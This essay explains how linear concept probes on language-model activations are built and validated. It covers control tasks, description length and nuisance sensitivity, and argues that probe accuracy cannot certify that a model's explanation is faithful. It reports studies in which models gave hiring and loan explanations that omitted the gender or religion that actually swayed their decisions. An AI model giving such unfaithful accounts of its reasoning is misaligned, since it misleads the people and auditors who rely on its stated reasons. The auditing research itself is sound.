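# Concept probes as evidence that a model used a concept, and the circularity of checking explanations against activations

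## What a concept probe is and what it is asked to certify

A concept probe is a simple classifier that predicts a human-named concept, such as "this review is negative" or "this applicant has experience", from the internal state of a neural network. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network holds at a given stage of its processing. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea to 2015 studies of word vectors. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied it to image-recognition networks and compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in the network without changing it.

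Probes have since also been used to check the reasons language models give for their recommendations. Models now screen job applicants and assess loans, and the reasons they usually give can be wrong. An auditor therefore looks for something inside the model to compare those reasons with, and a probe is an obvious candidate. Whether a probe is suitable for this depends on what it measures.

### Activations

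A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. A 40-layer model processing a 1,000-token résumé produces 40,000 of these vectors, each typically several thousand numbers long.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer does not replace the activation at a position but adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update, leaving out some rescaling, as

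h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ. The attention term brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP term (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms what is already at the position. The running sum is called the residual stream. Because of attention, the activation at the last token of a résumé can carry information about the whole document, so a probe may need only that one vector. Layers add to the stream, so information from an early layer can still be there many layers later, whether or not anything downstream uses it.

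### Building and testing a linear probe

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to sort applications for nursing jobs. The model recommends one applicant and writes that it relied on her experience. An auditor wants to know whether the model represents experience at all.

She collects a few thousand résumés and asks people to mark each one "experienced" or "not experienced". She runs every résumé through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and stores the activation h at one chosen layer and token position. She puts some of the résumés aside for testing. On the rest she fits a score

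s(h) = w·h + b

where w holds one weight for each number in h, the product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and b is a constant. There are two common ways to find w. Logistic regression searches for the w and b that bring the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)) as close as possible to the labels. The difference of class means needs no search: w is the average activation of the experienced applicants minus the average activation of the others.

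To illustrate the second recipe, suppose activations had only two entries, and experienced applicants averaged (3, 1) while the others averaged (1, 1). Then w = (2, 0), and setting b = −4 makes the score zero halfway between the two averages. A new résumé with activation (2.5, 4) scores 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 − 4 = 1, which is on the experienced side. With either recipe, w gives a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along it an activation lies. Using a linear probe therefore assumes that the concept corresponds to a direction. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

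The test uses the résumés put aside earlier. Accuracy, the share of correct classifications, is the simplest measure, but it misleads when one class dominates. If nine applicants in ten have experience, a probe that always predicts "experienced" is right 90% of the time. Many studies therefore report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two experienced applicants score 3 and 1, and two inexperienced ones score 2 and 0, the experienced applicant scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

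A concept is decodable when a probe predicts its labels well on held-out data. A linear probe's failure is weaker evidence that the concept is not decodable, because the activations may hold the information in a form that no single direction captures.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model's first attempt at a programming task would pass the task's unit tests. The probe received a single activation vector, taken at the last token of the task before the model had written any code. Its average AUROC was 0.881 over 50 random splits of the data. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, so part of the probe's apparent information about correctness could be information about the length of the question. The practical survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) warns that results also shift with the labelling and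 the token position. A reported AUROC applies only to the layer, position and labelled examples used to measure it.

### Where the labels come from

The probe learns to reproduce its labels, which never come from the model's own reasoning and usually describe the input. The four experiments in *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) included restaurant reviews that came with labels for the sentiment of each aspect, such as food or service, and product reviews labeled for negation using a word list. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) took its race and gender groups from a synthetic dataset whose scenario templates another language model had written. The code study instead labeled the model's output by running tests, but a failed test describes the program, not how the model arrived at it.

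Belinkov separates the original model, trained on its own task, from the probing classifier, trained afterwards on a different dataset with different labels. Only the stored activations connect the two. The hospital's auditor trained her probe on her annotators' judgments of who is "experienced". She could have computed the same AUROC without ever asking the model whom to hire, because the procedure doesn't use the model's hiring recommendations.

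She would prefer résumés labelled "the model relied on experience here". No such labels exist, because of what it means for an explanation to be right.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge would trust it even though it misrepresents the model's reasoning.

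An explanation's usefulness, like its persuasiveness, does not show that it is accurate about what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, but every highlight would misstate what the model had relied on.

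The nursing example has a real counterpart in *Walk the Talk?*, where Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, now an old model, to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, the model preferred the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and personal traits, but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the model preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never cited gender.

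Newer models show the same pattern in subtler form. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found that adding one sentence about an applicant's religion could reverse Claude Sonnet 4's loan decision. The model called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern when it rejected the application, and said creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when it approved it. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

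Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, distinguish two faults in explanations. An explanation is incomplete if it leaves out something that influenced the answer, as the nursing explanations left out gender, and unsound if it cites something that had no influence. An auditor who reads "I relied on her experience" has to consider that experience may have had no influence, or that it may have influenced the answer alongside something the model did not mention.

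These experiments change the input and observe the answer. They can show that a stated reason does not fit the model's behaviour, but they do not show the computation that produced the answer. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a recent audit of hiring systems, checks whether a model's assessments agree with the résumé and with the permissions in force. It explicitly does not claim to establish whether an explanation represents the model's internal computation.

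Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human graders cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because people who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. For much the same reason, nobody can supply correct answers to train or test against. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, so they want faithfulness graded by degree rather than judged yes or no.

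Auditors check an explanation against a probe because nobody can check it directly against the model's reasoning. This is circular, because nobody can directly check that the probe has found the concept the model reasons with either. Other measures of faithfulness have the same problem, and part of Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, tests how reliable the existing metrics are.

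### Four claims behind "the model relied on experience"

An auditor can still check a probe piece by piece, provided she keeps apart several claims that are easy to run together. Suppose her probe for experience scores well on held-out résumés, and gives a high score to the applicant whom the model recommended. She might want to conclude any of the following, in increasing order of strength:

1. Experience is decodable: a score fitted to the activations predicts the annotators' labels on new résumés.
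2. The score follows experience, and not age, résumé length or some other attribute that tends to accompany it.
3. The model uses what the score measures: its recommendations depend causally on its internal representation of experience.
4. That use produced this recommendation, for this applicant, in the way the explanation says.

Her AUROC supports only the claim that experience is decodable. (Even there she needs to rule out that the probe learned the labels by itself, for which researchers use control tasks with random labels.)

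Klein's job experiment shows that a probe with a high AUROC can also measure something other than its intended concept, in this case gender. Klein trained probes to distinguish biographies of surgeons from biographies of nurses. In the training data, 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women, close to the natural rates in the dataset. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.998. Klein then used a language model to change only the gender of the person described, through pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. In one of the two models tested, Qwen2.5-7B, this edit moved the occupation score by between 9% and 42% of the average distance between surgeons and nurses. The size of the shift depended on the probe, even though all these probes were statistically as good as the best one.

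A probe's score can also track its concept closely when the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. One reason is that the residual stream can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Philosophers draw the same distinction. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates information (activity inside a system correlates with something in the world) from use (that activity plays a role downstream), and notes that probing relies on information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal that a pattern of activations represents something only if the system uses the information in it to perform the task.

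Showing that a model uses a concept requires an intervention. Karvonen and Marks intervened on models making hiring decisions. Across the models they tested, adding realistic details such as a company's name and culture produced gaps of up to 12% in interview rates between demographic groups. In the open models, they computed race and gender directions as differences of mean activations, then shifted each activation along those directions to the midpoint between the two groups. The gaps typically fell below 1% and always stayed below 2.5%. This is evidence that something along those directions affected the decisions, which a probe's held-out accuracy could not have provided.

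In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) place interpretability claims on Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Decodability is on the lowest rung because it is only an association. The second rung covers the average effect of an intervention on a model's decisions. The top rung covers single cases, such as whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the method had established. They inferred the strength of a claim largely from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, so the figure is a better measure of how easily readers can be misled than of how often researchers are wrong.

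The hospital's applicant, or the one it turned down, is asking a top-rung question. Even if the model does use experience across thousands of résumés, it may have decided this case on something else, just as a shift of 3.7 points in loan approvals does not show whether religion decided any one borrower's rejection. The explanation also claims that experience counted in her favour, not just that it mattered, and by leaving out her gender it implies that her gender did not count.

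## Checking that the probe has not learned the labels by itself

A probe's held-out score depends on both the activations and the probe. A probe with many adjustable weights and plenty of labelled examples can memorise a long list of cases, whether or not the model organises its activations around the concept. The hospital's auditor therefore needs to know how well her probe would have scored on meaningless labels.

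### Random labels for each word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built such a check for part-of-speech tagging, the task of marking every word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. They took activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, and first trained a probe to predict the correct tag out of 45. Then they made a control task. For each distinct word in the vocabulary (a word type) they drew one tag at random, and they gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. If the draw makes "love" a preposition, it is a preposition in every sentence. They trained the same kind of probe on the same activations with these random tags, and subtracted:

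selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

The random tags do not depend on grammar, so a probe can get them right only by identifying each word from its activation and applying the tag it memorised for that word. Because words recur, the memorised tags also apply in held-out sentences.

On ELMo's first layer, Hewitt and Liang found the following accuracies, in percent:

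| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large multilayer probe are equally good at the real task. But the multilayer probe also reaches 92.8% on random labels, so its 97.3% on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. The control shows that the probe could have memorised the real tags, though it may not have. The linear probe also memorised a good deal. Shrinking the multilayer probe's hidden layer helped, but the usual remedy at the time, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not.

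Hewitt and Liang also used the linear probe to compare two layers. Accuracy was slightly higher on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Their explanation is that the first layer is closer to the input, so a probe can more easily identify the word, which helps greatly in predicting its part of speech.

They applied the same probe to an untrained network, as a random-model baseline, to measure how much of a score comes from the input and the network's architecture. The untrained network reached 96.3% accuracy, almost level with ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6. From accuracy alone, one might have concluded that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

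### Whether a probe can be too good

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a probe that reads a property and a probe that learns the task. For them, probing means estimating mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing an activation R reduces the uncertainty about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

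The mutual information I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) is how much knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label T. An imperfect probe leaves more uncertainty than necessary, so it gives a lower bound on I(T; R). A more accurate probe gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best probe available, however complex. If the probe learned the task from the activations, the information must have been in them.

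They next point out that the network computes its activations from the input sentence S, and that computation cannot add information (the data-processing inequality), so I(T; R) can never exceed I(T; S). If no two sentences produce the same activations, which is a mild assumption for vectors of real numbers, one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from the activations, and the two quantities are equal. The activations for a résumé would then hold exactly as much information about the applicant's experience as the résumé does. The same would be true of an untrained network that gives different résumés different activations. A strong enough probe would recover anything that can be computed from the input, and we would learn nothing about this particular model from its success.

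*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) lists features of information theory that clash with intuitions about machine learning, including the rule that processing never helps. Processing does help a network, because it puts information into a form that later layers can use. Pimentel and colleagues accept that how easily information can be extracted is probably what many users of simple probes care about. They call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction but do not offer one.

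They do offer a different control, which degrades the activation instead of randomising the labels. For example, they replace the activation with a fixed vector for the word that ignores the rest of the sentence, and measure how much information is lost. The language model BERT held more information about part-of-speech tags than such fixed vectors in only five of eleven languages, and never by more than 9%. In Turkish the estimated gain was −4.2%. True information cannot go down when context is added, so the negative figure reflects the limits of probes trained on finite data, whereas the theorem is about perfect probes, which auditors don't have.

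Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the original distinction in the same mathematical terms. They split a probe's average loss into

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + (the probe's shortfall from the best possible probe)

A low loss can come from informative activations or from a probe that has learned the task well, and the loss alone is not enough to distinguish them. Zhu and Rudzicz also show that two criteria for choosing a probe, one based on randomising the labels and the other on degrading the activations, have nearly the same error in theory. Their experiment is less convincing. Across more than 10,000 probe configurations, the rank correlation between the two criteria was between 0.09 and 0.16, depending on the language. They call this high agreement because the correlation between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single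 criterion is about as low. It seems safer to conclude that the choice of measure has a large effect on which probe looks best.

### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, found a way to measure something close to ease of extraction. Imagine that Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block of t₁ labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on to the end. The total cost is

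L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i+1 | activations of block i+1)

where K is the number of possible labels and pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels of the next one. Suppose there are eight examples and two possible labels. The first four labels cost one bit each. If the probe then gives each remaining label a probability of 0.9, those four cost about 0.6 bits together, for a total of 4.6. If the labels are random and the probe can do no better than 0.5, the total is 8. A pattern that a probe picks up from few examples gives a short code, and one that it has to learn case by case gives a long code.

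Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment using a probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 holds ELMo's word vectors before the model adds any context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%), real / random tags | Description length (kilobits), real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took nearly twice as many bits to encode. Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Whether layer 1 or layer 2 had the higher accuracy depended on the random seed, but their description lengths stayed well apart. Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly. In a related tagging experiment, accuracy was only about two points lower with a randomly weighted ELMo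 than with the trained one, but the description length rose from 192 to 294 kilobits.

The first layer is better for parts of speech by description length, but the second is better by selectivity. Voita and Titov rank the layers by description length on the real tags alone, whereas selectivity subtracts accuracy on random tags from accuracy on real ones. If we compare description lengths in the same way, subtracting the real length from the random length, the second layer is again ahead, by 602 to 419. Real tags are easier to learn from the first layer, and random tags are harder to memorise from the second, but neither fact establishes which layer "represents" parts of speech better.

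### Control accuracy also depends on the model

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan tested this on GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting* (2022). If accuracy on the control task depended only on the probe, resetting the model's weights to random values should not change it. Instead, accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7% for a multilayer probe and from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear one.

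They had a reason to be suspicious, because two baselines ranked their own method in opposite ways. The method replaces the external probe with a trained prefix that gets GPT-2 itself to output the tag. It had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points, which made it look the most prone to learning the task by itself. But when they tested it with the real tags on the untrained network, it looked the least prone. It scored 13.1%, barely above always guessing the most common tag, while the multilayer probe reached 47.9%.

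The objection is sound, and Hewitt and Liang's description of the task partly supports it, since the probe has to identify the word from the activation before it can recall a tag. Control accuracy measures how well a given probe can memorise from given activations. This is still useful, because if the auditor's probe does almost as well on arbitrary labels as on real ones, she can't treat its real score as evidence about the model. Comparing selectivity between layers or models is much less reliable, because a layer can gain selectivity by making words harder to identify. It is better to report the real score, the control score and the untrained-model score separately than to give only a difference.

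### Matching the control to the shortcut

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. A word type recurs in many sentences, whereas a résumé usually appears once. A common substitute is to shuffle the labels across examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for a three-way classification in 13 models. Accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 on the real labels and averaged 0.332, which is chance, on the shuffled labels.

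We can learn little about memorisation from that result. The shuffled label of a new example is unrelated to anything the probe has seen, so even a probe with unlimited memory would score at chance. A plain shuffle can, however, rule out a leak between training and test data. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, uses random labels for this purpose and attributes any success on them to faults such as a badly constructed train-test split. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each of 191 questions about images a fixed random answer letter and reported selectivity above 25 points at one position in the model. We can learn little about memorisation from this either, because each question occurs only once and memorising the training questions would not help with the held-out ones.

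A stronger control needs something that recurs, as words do. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, found it in the position of a token. They had two models reason step by step, copied single activations from the reasoning into a run where the model had to answer at once, and labelled each activation by whether the answer then came out right. A linear probe predicted these labels with an average AUROC of 0.836 across 25 tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. But activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by estimating how far along it was. They trained two control probes:

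- The origin control gives all activations at the same position one random label. A probe can learn it only by recognising the position and memorising its label. Its average AUROC was 0.615, so the real probe was not merely looking up arbitrary labels by position.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the link to particular questions is gone. Its AUROC was 0.552, which rules out the shortcut of predicting each position's success rate.

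The real probe beat the within-position control in all 25 tasks. It did the same for the second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, but the narrowest margin there was only 0.042. Mehrafarin and Konstas also kept all activations from one question on the same side of the train-test split, so training on one part of a question's reasoning could not raise the probe's test score on another part.

Braun tests whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training by probing for a difference between suspect items and items the model cannot have seen. If the two sets differ in topic or style, a probe can tell them apart even if the model has memorised nothing. As the main control, Braun therefore trains a second classifier on surface features such as length, punctuation and character sequences, which do not depend on what the audited model computes. On WikiMIA, a test set that separates older from newer Wikipedia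 text, this classifier alone reached an accuracy of about 0.855. A probe's success there is no evidence of memorisation, so Braun's protocol gives no verdict. On two well-matched pairs of sets, the classifier scored between 0.490 and 0.521, so a probe could not have relied on the features Braun listed, though it might have used other surface differences.

Subtracting the surface classifier's score from the probe's score can produce false evidence of memory. Braun tested this method on simulated data that contained no memory. As the surface features grew from 96 to 1,200 dimensions, the false alarm rate rose from 3% to 99%. The larger feature set was harder to fit from limited data, so the surface classifier got worse and the probe looked better by comparison. Braun then tested how separability changes across layers, relative to a baseline estimated from the unseen items. This baseline was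 so noisy that accounting for the noise raised the p-value of the only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

Another option is to match on surface features instead of subtracting them. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which probes a small model for the meaning categories of words, shuffles labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length and vector size. If the probe beats that control, those features do not explain its accuracy. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) keeps whole types of scenario out of the training data so that a probe cannot rely on recurring settings.

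The hospital's auditor can adapt these designs. If many résumés come from a few agencies, her probe may have learned which agencies send experienced nurses. She could give each agency one random label in one test, shuffle the real labels within each agency in another, and see how far the score falls in each. A text-only classifier would be harder to interpret because the résumés state the nurses' experience. The classifier should therefore do well for legitimate reasons, and its success would mainly confirm Pimentel and colleagues' point that the information was already in the input.

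### What high selectivity supports

Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property". That is too strong if "the target property" means the concept in the probe's name. Klein's probes for telling surgeons from nurses partly followed gender, and a probe like that can easily pass a control task. Gender predicts random labels no better than occupation does, so the probe would be much more accurate on real labels than on random ones in either case. These controls also don't test whether the model's own decision depends on what the probe reads. High selectivity supports only the first of the four claims the auditor might want to make, that experience is decodable.

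## Checking that the score follows the concept and not a correlate

Even after an auditor shows that her probe did not merely memorise its labels, she may not know what it measures. Experienced nurses tend to be older, for example, so a score that partly follows age would also rank nurses well by experience. Age is then a nuisance, meaning an attribute that is distinct from the target concept but may be correlated with it.

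Klein uses a small example to show why even a perfect AUROC cannot rule this out. Let T be 1 for experienced applicants and 0 for the rest, and let N be 1 for older applicants and 0 for younger ones. Compare a score equal to T with a score equal to T + αN, where α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the scores are:

| Applicant | T | T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced, older | 1 | 1.5 |
| Experienced, younger | 1 | 1 |
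| Inexperienced, older | 0 | 0.5 |
| Inexperienced, younger | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, every experienced applicant scores higher than every inexperienced one, so both scores have an AUROC of 1. But changing only an applicant's age leaves T the same and moves T + 0.5N by 0.5, half as much as changing her experience would. With α = 0.9, age would count almost as much as experience, and the AUROC would still be 1.

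This matters when the auditor uses the score to check an explanation. Suppose the model recommends an older applicant with no experience and writes that it relied on her experience. Her score, T + 0.5N, is higher than that of a younger applicant with the same record, so the probe gives some support to the false explanation.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Psychologists have long had this problem, because they can't observe traits such as intelligence directly either. They ask whether a measure has construct validity, meaning that it captures the concept it is named after. Campbell and Fiske asked for two kinds of evidence in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). Convergent evidence is agreement between independent ways of measuring the same trait. Discriminant evidence shows that a measure does not agree too closely with measures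 of other traits.

Their classic example of failure is a test of social intelligence. In data from 1936, three of its subtests (memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of mental states) correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but with three subtests of general mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. The data therefore provided no evidence that the social subtests measured a distinct trait.

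A score can legitimately correlate with something other than its target. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), who brought these ideas to computational systems in *Measurement and Fairness*, use socioeconomic status as an example. In the United States it is related to race, so a measure of it would be suspect if it showed no correlation with race, or if it correlated perfectly with gender. Similarly, an experience score should correlate with age if experience does. Klein requires that the score not depend on the nuisance once the target is held fixed.

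Jacobs and Wallach also warn that agreement with an unvalidated measure can give a false sense of security. Two reoffending risk scores may agree because both use arrests as a proxy for crimes. Similarly, two probes for work experience trained on the same résumés may agree because both track age.

### Klein's experiment

Klein tested discriminant evidence for probes in four settings with two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. One was the surgeon-and-nurse experiment, in which gender is the nuisance. In another, the probes scored restaurant reviews for sentiment about the service, and the nuisance was sentiment about the food. The other two used product reviews with negative sentiment as the target. The nuisance was negation in one and use of the first person in the other.

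Klein resampled the training data so that target and nuisance agreed in 50%, 70% or 90% of examples. At 50%, the nuisance gives no information about the target. Klein fitted 70 ordinary probes per model at each setting, varying the layer and the fitting method.

Three measures describe how a score depends on the nuisance:

- Leakage is the score's ability to predict the nuisance among examples with the same target label. Klein computes the AUROC for the nuisance within each target class and averages its distance from 0.5. In the example above, T has a leakage of 0 and T + 0.5N has the maximum, 0.5.
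- The conflict test is the AUROC for the target on only those examples where target and nuisance disagree, such as experienced younger applicants and inexperienced older ones. T + 0.5N still passes perfectly, because 1 is more than 0.5, whereas T + 1.5N would fail completely. A score of −N would also pass, so Klein treats the test as a stress test and not as a measure of validity.
- Counterfactual nuisance sensitivity is the average change in the score when an edit changes only the nuisance, divided by the average gap between the target classes. It is 0 for T and 0.5 for T + 0.5N. A value of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as much as changing the target would.

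The last measure depends on good edits. Crowd workers had written those for the restaurant reviews, and for the rest Klein had a language model make small replacements, such as changing "doesn't work" to "fails" to remove a negation. Two language models then compared the texts without being told which was edited. Klein kept a pair only if both rated the target unchanged and reported no serious loss of fluency or meaning. They also had to report a change in the nuisance, except in the product reviews, where Klein used a word list to check it. The models accepted 93% of the gender edits but only 41% of the food edits. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, showed how much a score moves when neither target nor nuisance changes.

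On the restaurant reviews, 94% of the accepted pairs were correct according to existing human labels. The negation edits were less reliable. In a sample of the accepted ones, one additional language model labeled 12% as wrong and another labeled 22% as wrong, mostly because the edit had changed the opinion or its strength.

### Equal accuracy, different sensitivity

The table shows the results when target and nuisance agreed in 90% of the training data. It covers only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

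| Target / nuisance | Equivalent probes, Qwen / Gemma | Nuisance sensitivity, Qwen | Nuisance sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service / food sentiment | 9 / 8 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse / gender | 65 / 61 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative sentiment / negation | 45 / 60 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative sentiment / first person | 27 / 49 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

Gender edits moved the scores of the 65 occupation probes for Qwen by 9% to 42%. The restaurant probes were even more sensitive. Rewriting the reviewer's opinion of the food could move the "service" score most of the way to the opposite class. Placebo edits typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06.

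The auditor cannot reliably avoid nuisance sensitivity by picking the most accurate probe. Among competitive probes, the rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38. For Gemma, more accurate probes tended to be less sensitive to food sentiment but more sensitive to gender. Testing whether the probe responds to edits of the target concept does not rule out nuisance sensitivity either. All the near-best restaurant probes responded strongly to edits of the service sentiment, but their sensitivity to food sentiment varied from almost none to almost a full class gap.

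The product reviews suggest that the sensitivity comes from correlations in the probe's training data. When Klein made both nuisances agree with the target in 90% of that data, median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation, even though in ordinary reviews negation is about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones and the first person is equally common in both. An auditor therefore has to check whether a nuisance goes together with her concept in her training data, even if the two are unrelated outside it.

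### What balancing and erasure repair

A correlate of the concept can affect the score of a difference-of-means probe, whose direction w is the difference between the class averages. Suppose experience adds (1, 0) to an activation and older age adds (0, 1). If 90% of experienced applicants and 10% of the others are older, the class averages are (1, 0.9) and (0, 0.1), so w = (1, 0.8). Changing only age then moves the score by 0.8, and changing only experience moves it by 1. In a noisy simulation of the same form, Klein measured a sensitivity of about 0.75. If half of each class is older, the averages are (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), so w = (1, 0) and age no longer affects the score.

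Balanced training data had much the same effect in the real models. For gender, negation and first person, the average shift under nuisance edits stayed within 0.08 of zero. For food sentiment, the near-best Qwen probes still had sensitivities of 0.02 to 0.28. Shifts in individual reviews also went in opposite directions and partly cancelled in the average. The median probe had an average signed shift of 0.07 but an average absolute shift of 0.25.

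One reason is that the model may represent two attributes along overlapping directions. If older age adds (0.6, 0.8) in the example, balanced training still gives w = (1, 0), but changing the age now moves the score by 0.6. Klein found a large overlap between the directions for food and service, with a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83 (perpendicular directions have a cosine of 0, and identical ones have a cosine of 1).

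Nuisance erasure addresses the overlap by removing the nuisance's direction from the activations before fitting the probe. Klein estimated that direction from the average difference between nuisance groups within each target class. In the example, removing the age direction (0.6, 0.8) leaves w = (0.64, −0.48). Changing age then doesn't affect the score, because 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0, but changing experience still moves it by 0.64.

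When the training data had 90% agreement, erasure reduced the gender sensitivity of a Qwen occupation probe from 0.22 to 0.07 with no meaningful loss of AUROC. First-person sensitivity also fell, from 0.17 to 0.07. Neither reached zero, so one estimated direction probably did not capture everything the edits changed.

Klein also tried choosing probes by the conflict test, which requires nuisance labels but no edits, instead of by AUROC. Among ordinary Qwen probes, this lowered sensitivity to gender from 0.22 to 0.13 and to food from 0.69 to 0.54. When the candidates included erased probes, the figures fell to 0.03 and 0.34. The average loss in AUROC was at most 0.012 in either case, which seems worth accepting for an auditor who wants to know what her score measures.

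Even a moderate correlation between concepts in the training data can be harmful. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) varied the correlation between concepts such as sentiment and subject area, and found that probe scores tracked their own concepts consistently up to a correlation of about 0.5, which is 75% agreement for two balanced yes-or-no attributes. Yet at only 70% agreement, Klein's near-best Qwen probes for service had food sensitivities between 0.15 and 0.54. A score can track its own concept well and still move when another concept changes, as T + 0.5N does.

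### When an edit cannot isolate the nuisance

Some nuisances are hard to edit separately. Changing a nurse's age to 25, for example, means also changing her twenty years of experience. Klein had a similar problem with online comments, where the target was toxicity and the nuisance was a mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people. Swapping the group often changed what the comment claimed, and the judges accepted only 13% of the swaps in one direction and 29% in the other.

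The conflict test could still be run. With training data at 90% agreement, every near-best toxicity probe scored below 0.5 on it, meaning that more than half the time the probe ranked a harmless comment about these groups above a toxic comment that mentioned neither. Lu (2026) used conflict cases in the same way in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* to show that probes for correct answers often follow the model's own judgement of its answer.

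Another option is to measure how much the activations add to what the nuisance already predicts. *Conditional probing* (2021) trains one probe on a baseline alone, with zeros in place of the activation, and a second on the baseline and the activation together. The second probe's improvement over the first is what the activation adds. For the hospital's auditor, the baseline could contain age, gender and résumé length.

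Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places a probe's score on a scale between a floor and a ceiling:

share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

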